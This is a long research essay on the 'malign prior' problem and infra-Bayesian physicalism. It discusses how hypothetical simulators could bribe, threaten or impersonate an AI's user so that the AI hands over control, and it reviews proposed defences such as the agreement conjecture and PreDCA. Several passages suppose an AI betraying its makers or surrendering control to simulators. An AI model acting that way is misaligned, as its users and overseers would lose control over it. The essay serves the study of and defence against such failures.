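Uncertainty about the simulators weakened the bribe, because in the worst case nobody would deliver the reward, but it strengthens the threat. For an agent that judges by its worst-off copy, the worst case is that the simulators carry out their threat, so if it has Knightian uncertainty about them, it behaves as if they will. The agent also can't rule this out from experience. Kosoy thinks that even in the new framework an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't.

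The new transform also has a mathematical drawback. Ogren gives the example of a world with only one possible physical state and a program that outputs 1 or 2. If the agent is completely uncertain about the output, the conservative transform implies that the universe isn't running the program. If the agent then narrows its hypothesis to an output of 1, the program counts as running. More information has introduced a possibility that the agent had ruled out, which can't happen under the 2021 transform. Kosoy and Appel feared that this kind of defect would interfere with learning, although Kosoy now finds the revised framework more natural overall.

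Designers could adopt the conservative transform and keep the best-off rule, which would still protect a selfish agent from threats to its copies. But this would defeat much of the purpose of the change. If an agent wants to prevent suffering in simulations, simulators can threaten to cause it, and the 2021 agent is safe from such threats only because it lacks that preference.

### Copies inside a predictor

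Some simulators run copies of the agent only to predict what it will do, not to reward or punish the copies. Even these simulations can change a selfish agent's choice.

Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent to pay, and the agent loses 0.6 if it pays and 0.5 if it doesn't. On heads, the agent loses 0.2 if it would have paid on tails and 0.7 if it wouldn't. To find out which, the predictor runs a copy of the agent that sees tails. Kosoy and Appel call rules like this pseudocausal laws. Under a causal law, what happens depends only on what the agent has actually done, but under a pseudocausal law it can also depend to some extent on what the agent would have done in situations that didn't arise.

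A Cartesian agent that understands the rule pays. Its expected loss is (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4 if it is the kind of agent that pays, and (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6 if it isn't.

For a selfish physicalist agent, the universe contains two experienced histories when the coin lands heads, because the predictor's copy has seen tails. If the predictor lets a copy that refused go on to a pleasant life with a loss of 0.1, that copy's loss becomes the agent's loss on heads. Refusing then has an expected loss of (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3, so the predictor has bribed the agent not to pay, perhaps unintentionally.

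Kosoy and Appel suggest a partial solution that relies on monotonicity. If the predictor stops the copy as soon as it has answered, the copy gets the worst possible continuation of its history. If that continuation has a loss of 1.0, the copy is never the best-off one, and the scores return to 0.4 and 0.6. This works only if the predictor stops all its simulations, and a simulator who wanted influence would have no reason to do that. It also depends on the best-off rule, so an agent that averaged over its copies would need a different solution.

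### Agents that care about the world

Kosoy and Appel expect an unselfish agent to avoid this difficulty. Kosoy suggested to Filan that such an agent might care about a program that represents a whole society of interacting people.

The 2021 article defines a loss of this kind for an agent that cares about things it can't observe. The designers supply a transition rule, a program that computes the next state of the world from the current state, the agent's action and whatever nature contributes. A history counts only if the universe runs both the agent and the transition rule at every step, and the agent's observations match the computed states. If simulators show pictures of a thriving city to their copy of the agent without computing the city, a selfish agent may accept the pictures as a reward, but an agent with this loss gains nothing from them.

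The simulators could still compute the whole city. The definition again takes the minimum over all the histories that count, so the best version of the world determines the loss. With the numbers from the bribe example, the agent would give up Earth for a simulated city that thrives only if the agent obeys. The simulators now have to run a whole world instead of one agent's inputs. This takes far more computing power, but a civilisation with plenty of it may be able to do so.

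The monotonicity principle also permits a rule that adds up the value of different worlds, which would at least make the agent weigh what happens on Earth. If the value of a world is one minus its loss, obeying reduces Earth's value from 0.4 to 0.1, so the agent would reject any offer worth less than 0.3. The simulated city is worth 0.9, so the agent would still accept the offer.

This deal resembles acausal bargaining. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, one agent likes apples but lives where bananas grow well, and an agent in another universe likes bananas but lives where apples grow well. Each can work out that the other exists and grow the fruit the other likes, and both gain if they care about fruit in universes they will never see. Similarly, an agent that values a simulated city as much as a real one may get what it wants from the simulators, but the people on Earth lose their city.

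Kosoy and Appel also suggest a loss function that counts only copies in "baseline reality". In the bribe example, only the original would matter, so the loss would be 0.9 for obeying and 0.6 for refusing, and the agent would refuse. They left constructing such a function to future work. It looks difficult because a physicalist loss function can't distinguish Earth from a complete simulation of it.

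## Do malign hypotheses keep other advantages?

Christiano accepted that physicalism takes one advantage away from the simulators, but thought they had others. He and Kosoy argued about this in the comments on Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The argument began after John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, reviewed the article and predicted that the whole problem would disappear once somebody had a good theory of agents that are part of their own world.

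### Would a theory of embedded agents be enough?

Wentworth started from the guarantee that, given enough data, Solomonoff induction predicts as well as the best program in any world that a computer could generate. Simulators who distort its predictions must therefore eventually lose their influence. The guarantee fails if the world depends on what the predictor says, because the predictor is uncomputable and so is a world that depends on it. For example, someone could use a second copy of the predictor to find out what the first will forecast, and then make something else happen. AIXI has this difficulty at every step, since its actions affect what it observes next. Wentworth concluded that simulators are dangerous only where the theory already breaks down for other reasons. He expected a theory that fixed the breakdown to remove the danger from simulators too, and suggested that infra-Bayesianism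 might be an example, though he hadn't studied it enough to be confident.

Christiano saw a different cause. He thought simulators can do harm if the agent gets no feedback on some important decisions and the simulators can recognise those decisions. They predict honestly everywhere else, so they lose nothing. He couldn't see how a better treatment of embedded agents would change that. He thought the problem would be identical if one replaced Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself.

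Wentworth replied that feedback matters mainly as information, because if the makers can tell which decision is correct, they can train the system on enough examples beforehand to eliminate the simulators' influence. Christiano added that the makers must also find the right examples in time, because the first bad decision may be fatal even if everyone can see that it was bad.

Kosoy then brought up physicalism, a theory of the kind Wentworth had asked for, but she claimed less for it than he had hoped. She wrote that malign hypotheses would remain but would lose their astronomical advantage in description length. Christiano agreed about the advantage but denied that the problem had gone away. Kosoy's account supports Christiano against Wentworth's prediction, at least for physicalism, the only theory of embedded agents that anyone had worked out in this much detail.

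### The influence update

The next advantage Christiano named is the "influence update", which Xu calls the anthropic update. Simulators have this advantage because they can choose their targets.

A predictive hypothesis has a limited amount of probability to distribute over the sequences an agent might observe. Simulators have nothing to gain from lifeless worlds, worlds where nobody relies on a simplicity prior, or trivial decisions, so they don't need to predict these well and can put all their probability on the rest.

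Xu tried to estimate the size of this advantage. Simulators will prefer agents whose programming language makes the simulators' universe short to describe. Xu guessed that between one in a million and one in a billion universes contain such an agent. Simulators who consider only those universes can give each of them a million to a billion times as much weight. Xu also guessed that about one decision in a thousand is important enough to interest the simulators, which adds another factor of a thousand. The combined factor is between 10^9 and 10^12, or about 30 to 40 bits.

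Xu's second argument is based on how much an agent knows when it makes an important decision. It knows that it is using the Solomonoff prior, that a lot is at stake and which language defines its description lengths. Xu estimates that this knowledge takes a megabyte or more to describe, so every hypothesis that survives the evidence is at least that long. The 10 to 1,000 bytes needed for a universe with simulators are small by comparison, and the remaining bytes can specify whatever makes the simulators care about this particular decision. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the odds depend on the difference between the two hypotheses' lengths, and the true hypothesis can use the same megabyte. The estimate does show how little anyone knows about the real quantities, since a megabyte is eight million bits and the bridge rule in the running example took 500 bits.

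Part of the influence update remains even though a physicalist agent doesn't score its hypotheses on a stream of observations. A hypothesis's influence is its prior weight times the probability that its universe runs the agent on the history in question, and simulators can raise that probability by their choice of targets.

Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.999 and the malign one 0.001, and that events on Earth have a one in a thousand chance of ever putting the AI in a position to hand over control. Mu makes sure that its copy of the AI gets into that position. When the AI works out what to do there, the true hypothesis counts for 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, and the malign one also counts for 0.001. By concentrating on one rare decision, Mu has turned odds of about a thousand to one against it into even odds.

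Mu needs computing power for this because it can find the rare situation only by running our physics until the situation occurs. A factor of a thousand takes a few thousand simulated Earths, and Xu's full range would take billions or trillions. A civilisation that commands a whole universe might have enough computing power for that. But if our laws and starting state already determine that the AI will face the decision, the probability under the true hypothesis is one, and Mu can't improve on it.

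The formula for the loss of a policy also limits the damage. Let the malign hypothesis have weight w and the true one 1 − w, with all losses between 0 and 1. Compare the policy that the agent chooses with the policy that would be best for Earth. The chosen one can be better by at most w in the malign part of the total, so it can be worse by at most w in the true part:

expected extra loss on Earth ≤ w / (1 − w)

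With w = 0.001, the limit is about 0.001. Mu could get the agent to obey in a disastrous situation that has one chance in a thousand of arising, but not in an equally disastrous one that Earth is bound to reach. So the agent may still betray its makers in the rare cases that matter most to them, although the average over everything that could happen on Earth stays low. With w = 0.5, the limit is 1, which rules out nothing. The limit also holds for a Cartesian agent, but it is useless to Kappa, whose odds are 2^400 to 1 against the true hypothesis.

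### The thirty-bit limit

Kosoy answered Christiano that physicalism makes the problem much easier to treat with confidence thresholds, which consensus rules depend on. Christiano replied that such methods stop working once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999 per cent of the probability. For the methods to work, the true hypothesis therefore needs at least about one part in a billion (roughly 2^-30), which means it must come within about 30 bits of the malign ones. Christiano didn't think getting rid of bridge rules would be enough to bring it that close.

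The 30-bit figure is rough. Under Kosoy's question-asking rule, a gap that size could require about a billion questions. If users will tolerate only a thousand, the limit is nearer 10 bits. Either limit leaves little room. Xu's guesses about the influence update, if they carried over in full, would use up all 30 bits on their own.

### What if the simulators have simpler laws?

Christiano did not list every advantage he had in mind, but an obvious candidate is that the attackers' universe has shorter laws than ours. Kosoy herself described the attackers as living in such a universe when she explained the problem to Filan.

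In the running example, both sets of laws took 1,000 bits. Suppose instead that Mu's laws take 900 bits, while Kappa's bridge rule still takes 500 and Mu's output channel 100. For a Cartesian agent, the true hypothesis needs 1,500 bits and the malign one 1,000, so the malign one is 500 bits shorter. Without the bridge rule and the output channel, the true hypothesis needs 1,000 bits and the malign one 900. The malign hypothesis then starts out 2^100 times as probable as the true one, which is far outside Christiano's limit.

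Kosoy replied that once the bridge rules are gone, only the laws of physics are left, and asked what the malign hypothesis explains about those laws that the true hypothesis doesn't.

She did not spell out the calculation, but it seems to go as follows. Mu's universe matters only if it runs the agent on its actual history, which is full of evidence about our physics, so Mu must simulate a world with our laws. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* includes a penalty for this in the Cartesian case, where the malign hypothesis must specify both the simulators' laws and a pointer to the simulation that has ours. A physicalist agent needs no pointer, but it still has to consider how likely the simulators are to choose our laws from all those they could simulate.

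If the simulators choose our laws with probability 2^(−S), specifying that choice adds S bits to the malign hypothesis. Its lead is then P − P′ − S, where P is the length of our laws and P′ the length of Mu's. Simulators who picked laws at random, with the same preference for simplicity as the agent's prior, would have S = 1,000. The malign hypothesis would then be 900 bits behind, because it would contain a full description of both our physics and Mu's. It keeps its 100-bit lead only if Mu's inhabitants are almost certain to simulate a universe like ours.

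| Simulators | Length of their laws | Cost of choosing our laws | Malign lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose laws by simplicity alone | 900 bits | 1,000 bits | −900 bits |
| Choose among laws that allow intelligent life | 900 bits | 300 bits | −200 bits |
| Have a strong preference for laws like ours | 900 bits | 20 bits | 80 bits |
| Live under our laws | 1,000 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The 300 bits in the second row would be right if one set of laws in 2^700 allowed intelligent life. If life were rarer still, say one in 2^950, that figure would fall to 50 and the malign hypothesis would lead by 50 bits. So Kosoy's question has at least one possible answer, which is that simulators who want to influence AIs will run only universes in which somebody can build one. This would explain why our laws permit building AIs. Whether this explanation saves more than the 900 bits needed to state Mu's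 laws depends on how rare such permissive laws are, which nobody knows.

Mu could also simulate every set of laws up to a certain length instead of choosing among them. There are about 2^1,000 candidates of 1,000 bits, so a civilisation with anything like ordinary resources could not simulate them all. If some universe had that much computing power, it would probably run the agent on so many histories that the agent's choices would no longer make a difference there.

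But physicalism makes some things easier for Mu. Xu discusses obstacles for simulators who have to write into an output channel. The places with the shortest descriptions may be out of reach, perhaps because they lie in the first moments of the universe, before there is any life. Others may change too fast for any machine to control. Wyeth mentions that specifying a late date also lengthens the description. These obstacles don't affect simulators who target a physicalist agent, since they can run its program anywhere and at any time. They can therefore attack from more universes, including some in which life is late or slow, and the shortest laws among these universes may be shorter than before.

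Xu doubts that simulators with different aims would cancel out each other's influence on the agent. The simplest universe with an interest in a given decision may outweigh the rest. Even a hundred equal rivals could agree to divide the decisions by lot, so that each tries to influence one per cent of them, at a disadvantage of about 7 bits each.

### A constant that only simulators explain

Christiano had another reason to doubt that simulators matter much in practice. If an AI finds and runs a hypothesis that contains minds far cleverer than itself, it is wasting computing power that it could have used to be cleverer. Deleting the malign hypotheses would make it even less capable. Kosoy objected that the AI reasons about the simulators without running them. Christiano granted that this is better, but it still seemed to him a bad way to learn about the world. He thought the AI should learn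 whatever the simulators know and apply it directly.

Kosoy replied by supposing that metacosmology explained the precise value of the fine-structure constant. In her example, the constant has the value that simulators like to simulate, rather than just a value that allows life. She asked whether it wouldn't then be completely rational for the AI to think about the world by thinking about the simulators. Christiano's next comment did not address this question.

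Such a discovery would shift the odds even for a physicalist agent. Physicists know the constant to about ten significant digits, which take about 33 bits to write down. If the true hypothesis has to include them as a brute fact and the malign hypothesis implies them with no extra bits, the malign one gains 33 bits, slightly more than Christiano's limit allows. But the digits must follow from the simulators' universe. If the malign hypothesis has to state the simulators' favourite number, it needs those bits too. An AI that tried ten billion theories about the tastes of simulators would expect one to match ten digits by luck, and specifying that theory would also take about 33 bits.

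If the match were genuine, it is hard to see what mistake the AI would be making. Wyeth compares the Cartesian agent's reasoning to an argument for God, in which a thinker finds it unlikely that they would be a conscious being rather than a rock, infers that a conscious creator takes a personal interest in them, and tries to please that creator. The fine-structure constant is a different kind of evidence, because people can measure it too.

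The AI could still do harm, because a well-supported belief may be false, and because believing in the simulators doesn't settle whether to obey them. The AI's makers might agree that a simulation is likely but still want the AI to act to benefit an unsimulated Earth. A simplicity prior can't express that preference, so they would have to build it into the loss function or a rule about which actions are permissible.

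### Attackers who share our physics

The last row of the table describes simulators who don't need simpler laws or a special interest in ours. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, described such a case in a reply that Wyeth quotes. Two planets have the same laws of physics but may have different starting conditions. People on the first planet are trying to predict their future. The inhabitants of the second have colonised their universe and built a trillion physical reconstructions of the first, with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events.

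Wei Dai argues that under Solomonoff induction, each reconstruction has roughly the same weight as the original, because the simulators' technology adds nothing to the description. Together the reconstructions would then outweigh the real planet by about a trillion to one, or 40 bits. The simulators can also keep their advantage as uneventful years go by. Each time they alter a reconstruction and let it run for a while, they can stop it and use the resources to build a new one that matches the unaltered history up to that point.

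A physicalist agent ignores most of this. It counts the reconstructions as one if they contain the same history, so the 40 bits disappear. Only the difference in length between the two starting conditions remains, which could favour either side and might be small.

The closest attackers of this sort would be AIs that had seized control in an alternative history of Earth. They would know our physics and our planet from their own records, which might include brain scans of people who are also alive in our history. If the two histories diverged late enough, they might even have the target's source code. Their simulations could therefore be much more accurate than those run by the inhabitants of an alien universe, who would have to derive all of this from first principles.

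Kosoy told Filan that her physicalist account of quantum mechanics has no multiverse. Except in strange experiments where people put themselves in the position of Schrödinger's cat, there is one universe in which each measurable quantity has a particular value, with ordinary randomness. On this view, the history in which a hostile AI won is a way things might have turned out under the same laws, not something taking place alongside our own history.

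A single hypothesis, consisting of our universe's laws and starting state, can therefore cover both cases. It gives some probability to histories in which people build the agent and keep control, and some to histories in which a hostile AI takes over and runs copies of the agent to manipulate it. Description length doesn't favour either case, so the odds depend on how likely a takeover was and on what the victorious AI would simulate. People on Earth can at least investigate these questions, unlike the habits of civilisations in universes with other laws, and the odds could easily fall within Christiano's 30 bits.

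But a consensus rule that compares hypotheses would not detect the conflict. In the earlier example, an agent with equal weights on Earth and on the simulation preferred to hand over control. If one hypothesis covers both cases, handing over control is the better choice under that hypothesis, and there may be no other hypothesis with enough weight to block it. Designers could apply the rule to each possible history separately. They would then have to choose a probability below which a history can no longer block an action, and since every detailed history is extremely improbable, they would also have to decide which histories to group together.

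### Judging actions by their consequences

Christiano thought that ruling out malign hypotheses would require what he called a decision-theoretic approach. The agent has a utility function, which assigns a value to outcomes, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. It uses induction only to find out how its decision is connected with the things it values. Something like the universal prior still appears in the definition of utility, but it is no longer tied specifically to what this agent is about to experience. He expected a sensible version of this approach to solve the problems of embedded agents too, so the bridge rule would need no separate treatment.

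Christiano said that malign hypotheses dominate the predictions of his experiences but not the things he considers morally valuable. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to hand over control. If it asks what it will observe next, every simulator who copies its observations affects the answer. If it asks instead how much good or harm the decision will do, simulators count only for the good or harm they can bring about.

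Kosoy answered that physicalism already works in much this way, since it has no subjective expectations as such, only an equation for evaluating policies. Christiano then wondered what distinguished a physicalist agent. It seemed to him that they were comparing two agents with differently defined values, neither of which used Solomonoff induction directly, and that any approach that judges policies by their consequences would suffice. Kosoy replied that this was more or less true of updateless decision theory, in which an agent likewise chooses its whole policy in advance. She described physicalism as a precise version of that theory that defines the utility function's input more carefully.

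By the end of the exchange, Kosoy and Christiano agreed more than its tone suggests. Both wanted an agent that weighs consequences and doesn't merely forecast its own observations. Kosoy had a formal theory of such an agent, but Christiano doubted that removing bridge rules was the part that helped.

Neither version removes the advantage of simpler laws. If the utility function weights universes by simplicity, and Mu's inhabitants simulate our world, events in Mu's universe, which has 900-bit laws, count 2^100 times as much as events in ours. An agent that cares about both universes would sacrifice a great deal on Earth for a slight improvement in Mu's. Better induction would not stop it, because the agent would be predicting correctly and acting on its own values. Christiano's remark about moral value is reassuring only if the agent values what happens on Earth for some reason other than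 the length of our laws.

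## Would the agent and the person it serves agree about simulators?

Kosoy has another argument for physicalism, which doesn't depend on comparing the laws of two universes. She suspects that a physicalist AI and its user must reach compatible beliefs about simulators if they see nearly the same evidence. She has not proved this, but she hopes to prove a theorem modelled on a famous result about disagreement.

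### Aumann's theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two Bayesian reasoners have the same prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal, even if the reasoners have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows both probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

For example, someone rolls a fair four-sided die, and Alice and Bob each work out the probability that it shows either 1 or 4. Alice learns only whether the number is at most 2, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. The die shows 1. Alice knows that the number is 1 or 2, so her probability is 1/2. Bob knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3.

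They then tell each other their probabilities. Bob learns nothing from Alice's 1/2, because she would have said 1/2 for a 3 or a 4 as well. Alice learns from Bob's 1/3 that the number isn't 4, which she already knew, so she repeats 1/2. Bob can now rule out 3, because if the die showed 3, Alice would have just ruled out 4 and changed her answer to 0. That leaves 1 or 2, so Bob moves to 1/2 too.

To prove this, let M be the strongest statement that is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. M covers several cases that Alice can tell apart, and her probability for the event is a in each of them. Her probability for the event given M is an average over those cases, so it is also a. By the same reasoning, Bob's probability given M is b. If they started from the same prior, these two probabilities are the same, so a = b. If they started from different priors, the two probabilities can differ,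 and Alice and Bob can share all their evidence and still disagree.

### Why Cartesian agents disagree

Kosoy told Filan that she sees the attack on a Cartesian AI as a failure of this kind of agreement. The AI and its user see the same world from different vantage points, yet only the AI concludes that it is simulated. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply because they have no common prior, even if both use simplicity priors based on the same programming language. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an overview of her research programme, Kosoy (2023) explains that two such priors look alike as formulas but differ in meaning, because each refers to its own agent's actions and observations.

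In the earlier example, Mu's short output channel made Kappa almost certain that it lived in Mu's simulation. Kappa's user also needs a bridge rule, from quantum fields to a pair of human eyes. But Mu hasn't written the user's experiences into an easily described part of its universe. To explain what the user sees, the malign hypothesis has to specify the location of a pair of simulated eyes inside Mu's computers, which probably takes more bits than specifying the location of real ones. The user therefore concludes that the world is real. Sharing evidence wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because it doesn't come from the evidence.

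A reader of Kosoy's story about the Holy One asked whether she would come to believe the attackers herself if she studied metacosmology long enough. If she would, she seemed to be on their side, and if she wouldn't, a clever AI presumably wouldn't believe them either. Kosoy answered that the conclusion depends on who is reasoning. Simulators have an obvious motive to target the Holy One but no clear reason to target a milkmaid. Even a milkmaid who became convinced she was in a simulation might believe in a different kind of simulator, one interested in milkmaids.

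### The agreement conjecture

Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents, Alice and Bob, converge to compatible beliefs under the following conditions:

1. They live in the same physical universe.
2. They are in close causal contact, so that each can see what the other sees.
3. Neither has a privileged location in the universe.
4. They start from similar or compatible priors.
5. They have similar utility functions. Kosoy is not sure that this condition is necessary.

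Whether the agent and the person agree should not depend on how complicated it is to translate between their viewpoints. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives a shorter version, the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which mentions only a shared universe, similar priors and mostly shared evidence. A footnote there adds the qualification that physicalism has no update rule, so an agent's beliefs after seeing the evidence are not well defined in general. Saying that two physicalists agree is therefore a claim about how they behave.

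The first reason to expect agreement is that a physicalist hypothesis describes the universe and leaves out everyone's observations, so it has the same description length for Alice as for Bob. The second is that simulators in another universe who want to influence only Alice would still have to simulate Bob, because she watches him closely and would notice if they didn't. Bob is a physicalist, so he expects to have any experience that a universe gives to his program, whatever the purpose of running it. He therefore has as much reason as Alice to take that universe seriously.

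A hypothesis's influence on an agent is its prior weight times the probability that its universe runs the agent on the agent's history. Alice and Bob give the hypothesis the same prior weight, so its influence on them can differ only through that probability. If every simulation of Alice includes Bob, the probability is the same for both. If only one in a thousand includes him, the hypothesis has a thousand times less influence on Bob than on Alice, a difference of about 10 bits.

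If the conjecture is true, the AI will end up with hypotheses that contain its user and fit the user's beliefs, apart from differences due to the AI's better reasoning. Simulators could then influence the AI only through a hypothesis that the user ought to believe too. Kosoy expects to replace the informal argument with a theorem, but hasn't yet worked out the theorem's exact assumptions.

### Is the user a physicalist?

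The conjecture is about two physicalists, but the user is human, and Kosoy considers it unclear whether humans qualify as physicalists. In 2023, the main difficulty was the monotonicity principle, which human preferences seem to violate. In notes since added to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she writes that the revised formalism appears to solve this problem.

If humans are Cartesian agents after all, Kosoy suggests two other designs. One is a "transcartesian" AI, which would treat the user's viewpoint as special instead of its own. She has only sketched how this would work. It should bring the AI's beliefs closer to the user's, but it would also seem to bring back a bridge rule, this time the user's. Someone who controls a powerful AI is a much more attractive target than a milkmaid, so simulators could use their electron spins to encode that person's experiences instead of the AI's. The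 other design keeps the AI physicalist and translates the user's goals into physicalist terms. In that case, the conjecture doesn't apply to the pair.

A physicalist user might still have a different prior from the AI's. Kosoy expects the difference to resemble a change of programming language, preferably a small one. She thinks this wouldn't matter if agents could always learn from their mistakes, but it matters somewhat because some mistakes are irreversible. Suppose the AI's language favours Mu's laws over ours by 20 bits more than the user's language does. The AI will find Mu's universe about a million times as plausible as the user does, and no shared observation will reduce that factor until Mu departs from reality. Kosoy suggests that the AI may have to infer the user's prior and rely on it more.

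### Agreeing on something false

The AI and its user could agree and both be wrong. If Mu's laws were 100 bits shorter than ours, as in an earlier example, and Mu were certain to simulate our world, a physicalist AI and a physicalist user would both be almost sure they were in the simulation. Mu could then promise the simulated user a wonderful life if the AI hands over control. The AI would want to accept, and a user who reasoned the same way would tell it to.

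This AI counts as aligned under Kosoy's definition. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls an AI aligned when it approximately maximises the user's expected utility, calculated with the user's own beliefs. Kosoy uses the user's beliefs because people deciding which AI to run can judge the options only by what they believe. The AI can still know more than they do, because it can start from the same beliefs and gather more evidence. By this standard, an acausal attack is a problem because it gives the AI beliefs its user would not endorse. The agreement conjecture, if true, would solve that problem, but simulators could still succeed by convincing both the AI and the user.

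A real user is also unlikely to have worked out what a perfect reasoner with the same prior would think about other universes. If the AI says it must surrender to simulators, the user will have trouble telling whether it has reasoned better than they have or has fallen for an attack. The conjecture helps here only if the user can check that its assumptions hold for that AI.

### Do the goals have to match?

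A physicalist's beliefs show only in its choices, so two agents may need similar goals to agree about facts. As explained earlier, an agent that wants to see a green light can ignore a universe that runs it on every possible history, but an agent that dislikes pressing the left button can't. Even with the same prior, these two agents would act as though they disagreed about which universe they were in.

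If agreement about simulators requires similar goals, the argument becomes circular for an AI that takes its goals from its user. The AI has the right goals only if it correctly identifies the user. That depends on the two agreeing about simulators, which depends on the AI already having the right goals. Kosoy admits that this might make the theorem a "useless tautology".

Kosoy hopes to escape the circle in roughly the way a program called FairBot does, though she offers this only as a vague analogy. FairBot plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. It reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two FairBots will both find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice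 depends on the other's.

### A rough copy of the user

Simulators might not need to simulate the whole user, because the AI sees a face on a camera and words on a screen, and a much simpler program might produce both. Mu's universe would then run the AI but not the user's program, so the user could ignore that universe but the AI could not. The conjecture is supposed to rule out this kind of disagreement.

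Kosoy replies that the copy would have to be indistinguishable to the AI from a real person, and it is unclear whether anything less than a full simulation would be enough. She has also suggested that any copy that good might have to be an agent with similar goals. If not, designers could broaden the definition of an agent to include low-fidelity simulations. That would help the AI find somebody to serve in Mu's universe, but the AI and its user would still disagree, because the real user's program wouldn't be running there.

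The reply also assumes that the simulation has to fool the AI indefinitely, when it only has to fool the AI long enough for it to do something irreversible. An AI that has exchanged a few hundred messages with its user has much less information to check a simulated copy of that user against than one that has watched the same person for ten years.

### Is there a fact about which programs run?

Agreement also requires facts to agree about. Kosoy told Filan that programs provide a shared domain of truth, so agents with completely different viewpoints can still discuss which programs are running and what they output. But it is an open question whether there is an objective fact about which programs are "realised".

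Under the bridge transform, which programs count as running depends on what a hypothesis leaves uncertain. Every universe counts as computing 2 + 2, for example, because the hypothesis is already certain of the answer. A superintelligent AI could be certain of the outputs of many programs that its user can't work out. If it built this knowledge into its hypotheses, it would count those programs as running everywhere, and the user wouldn't. They could avoid this disagreement by treating later mathematical results as evidence, but they would have to start with compatible uncertainty about mathematics in their priors.

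Martín Soto, who wrote a critique of Kosoy's work in this area, pointed out another difficulty. Suppose a computer is running a program that searches for a proof that a formal theory is consistent. A second program, which is not running, searches for a contradiction in the theory, and we know that exactly one of the two will succeed. If the second program's output were different, the first's would be too, so the computer would show something else. The transform therefore counts both programs as realised. Soto concluded that the transform identifies which outputs the universe contains information about, rather than which programs the universe runs.

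He then supposed that the second program simulates a person who receives an electric shock if the search finds a contradiction, and outputs whether the person screamed. Running the harmless first program now seems to create a victim. Kosoy replied that a real or simulated person involves many other computations, including everything the person does during the search. The harmless program settles only the one bit about the scream, so the transform doesn't imply that the person exists. This is a good answer for a single bit, but a rough copy of a user settles far more than one bit about that user, and the answer there is less clear.

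The 2021 transform and the conservative one also give different results, as in the lamp example. If an AI relied on one and its user on the other, they could agree on every physical fact and still disagree about which programs their universe runs.

### Learning goals from a person

An AI that serves a user also has to find out what the user wants. In his exchange with Kosoy, Christiano warned that even an agent that judges actions by their consequences becomes vulnerable again if it defines its values by induction on its experiences, for instance by learning them from a human. He thought this would happen with or without bridge rules.

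The danger is that each hypothesis about the world implies something about whose wishes the AI has been observing. Under the malign hypothesis, the person the AI sees on camera is part of Mu's simulation. That person can behave exactly like the real user for years and then want whatever Mu wants on some question that has never come up. None of the AI's past observations are evidence against this.

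Defining the agent's goals can also reintroduce bridge rules. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel warned against translating quantum fields into paperclips for this reason, and a rule for finding one person's choices among the fields would have the same problem. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows that such a rule would have to specify details such as whether the person's input is the light on the retina or the electrical signals at the edge of the brain, and whether their inner monologue counts as output. If designers attach sensors to the person's muscles, the AI might learn to track the sensors instead of the muscles.

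Using the numbers from the running example, suppose this rule takes 500 bits in our universe, and Mu writes the supposed user's choices somewhere that takes only 100 bits to specify. The malign hypothesis then regains the 400-bit lead that physicalism removed.

### PreDCA

Kosoy's solution is to look for the user's program instead of the user's body. In 2022 she proposed PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. It combines the bridge transform with the 2021 article's measure of how well a program pursues a goal. Together they should allow the AI to find the agents in any hypothetical universe and work out what they want, without a separate rule for locating bodies or sensors. The AI then takes the following steps:

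1. **Detection:** In each hypothesis, it looks for its precursors, the agents on whom its existence depends. An agent is a precursor if it could have followed some policy under which the AI would never have run. The engineer who switched the AI on is one example.
2. **Classification:** It sorts the precursors into humans, irrelevant agents such as animals and earlier AIs, and potentially malign agents. It discards every hypothesis that contains a malign precursor.
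3. **Assistance:** In the remaining hypotheses, it combines the utility functions of the human precursors and acts on the result.

Simulators could have chosen not to run the AI, so they count as precursors, and the AI should discard their universe before they can influence it. The AI also gains nothing by changing people's desires, because it only considers what its precursors wanted before it began to affect them.

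The classifier would sometimes make mistakes, so the prior odds still matter. If the true and malign hypotheses start out equally likely and the classifier misses a thousandth of the malign weight, the true hypothesis ends up a thousand times as likely as the malign ones. If they instead start at the Cartesian odds of 2^400 to 1 in Mu's favour, the same classifier would leave the malign hypotheses about 2^390 times as likely as the true one.

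The definition of a precursor breaks down when a hypothesis makes it certain that somebody creates the AI, because supposing that they don't contradicts the hypothesis and leaves nothing to evaluate. Kosoy proposes also considering slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis in which the creation is uncertain. The problem could matter for simulators, because their offers are most persuasive when their behaviour is predictable. However, Kosoy thinks the AI's creation would plausibly depend on how the AI will behave, in which case the original definition works.

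Kosoy worried that the definition might have other major holes, and she had no concrete plan for the classifier, which would need input from outside computer science. Soto doubted that a model of human cognition would help much. Simulators can resemble humans as closely as the AI's search through hypotheses allows, so the model would have to be extremely precise to tell the two apart.

### Simulators who pass as the user

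Kosoy told Soto that she no longer thought the classifier was necessary. She now relied on the agreement conjecture and on a method for identifying the user by causal contact. The method measures how close an agent is to the AI by how quickly the actions of each affect what the other observes. The user should be closest because the AI starts out in a room with the user, who sees every character it prints, while a camera shows the AI much of what the user does.

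Soto described how simulators might exploit this. Mu could read the AI's output before the simulated person does, perhaps by slowing the simulation down, and respond with microscopic changes in what the AI perceives. Mu would then be in closer contact with the AI than the person is, so the AI would identify Mu as its user and work for it without threats or bribes.

Kosoy replied that the AI would count every agent within a fixed threshold as a user, not just the closest one, and would discard any hypothesis that has more than one user or none. Mu and the simulated person would both be within the threshold, so the AI would discard that hypothesis.

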